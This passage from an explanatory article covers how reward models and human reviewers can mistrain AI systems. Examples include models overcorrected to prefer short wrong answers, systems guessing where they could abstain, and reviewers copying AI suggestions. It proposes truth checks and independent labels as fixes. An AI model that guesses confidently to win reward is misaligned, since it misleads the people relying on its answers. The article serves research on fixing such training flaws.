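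Such corrections can overshoot. Developers of several newer reward models had selected training data to stop the models favouring long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models could now score a short wrong answer above a long right one.

### Better judgments to learn from

Checking outputs against the truth, as Wen and colleagues did in a further test, deals with the cause more directly. Developers can automate this for programs with thorough tests or for questions with agreed answers. They still need to reward the system for abstaining, because even a perfect check doesn't stop it from guessing.

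For other work, a person has to check the output against sources, which is less reliable. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online were no more accurate than the model, so a reward model trained on their verdicts would have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some people read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. The method might still be useful to a developer who wants ratings mainly to catch errors.

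Another option is to collect the reviewer's own label before showing the AI's suggestion. This helps most when several people label each case. If five people independently label a yes-or-no case and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% if they all follow an AI suggestion that is wrong that often.

The case for independent labels rests on this arithmetic and on the more systematic errors that Beck and colleagues describe, not on a measured improvement in a trained system. Independent labels also take longer to produce, and people may miss things that the AI would have found. A quicker compromise is to collect independent labels for a random sample of cases, including unanswerable ones, and compare them with labels from reviewers who saw the AI's suggestions. If reviewers who saw the suggestions answer many more of the unanswerable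 cases, the developer can identify the bias before training on their labels.
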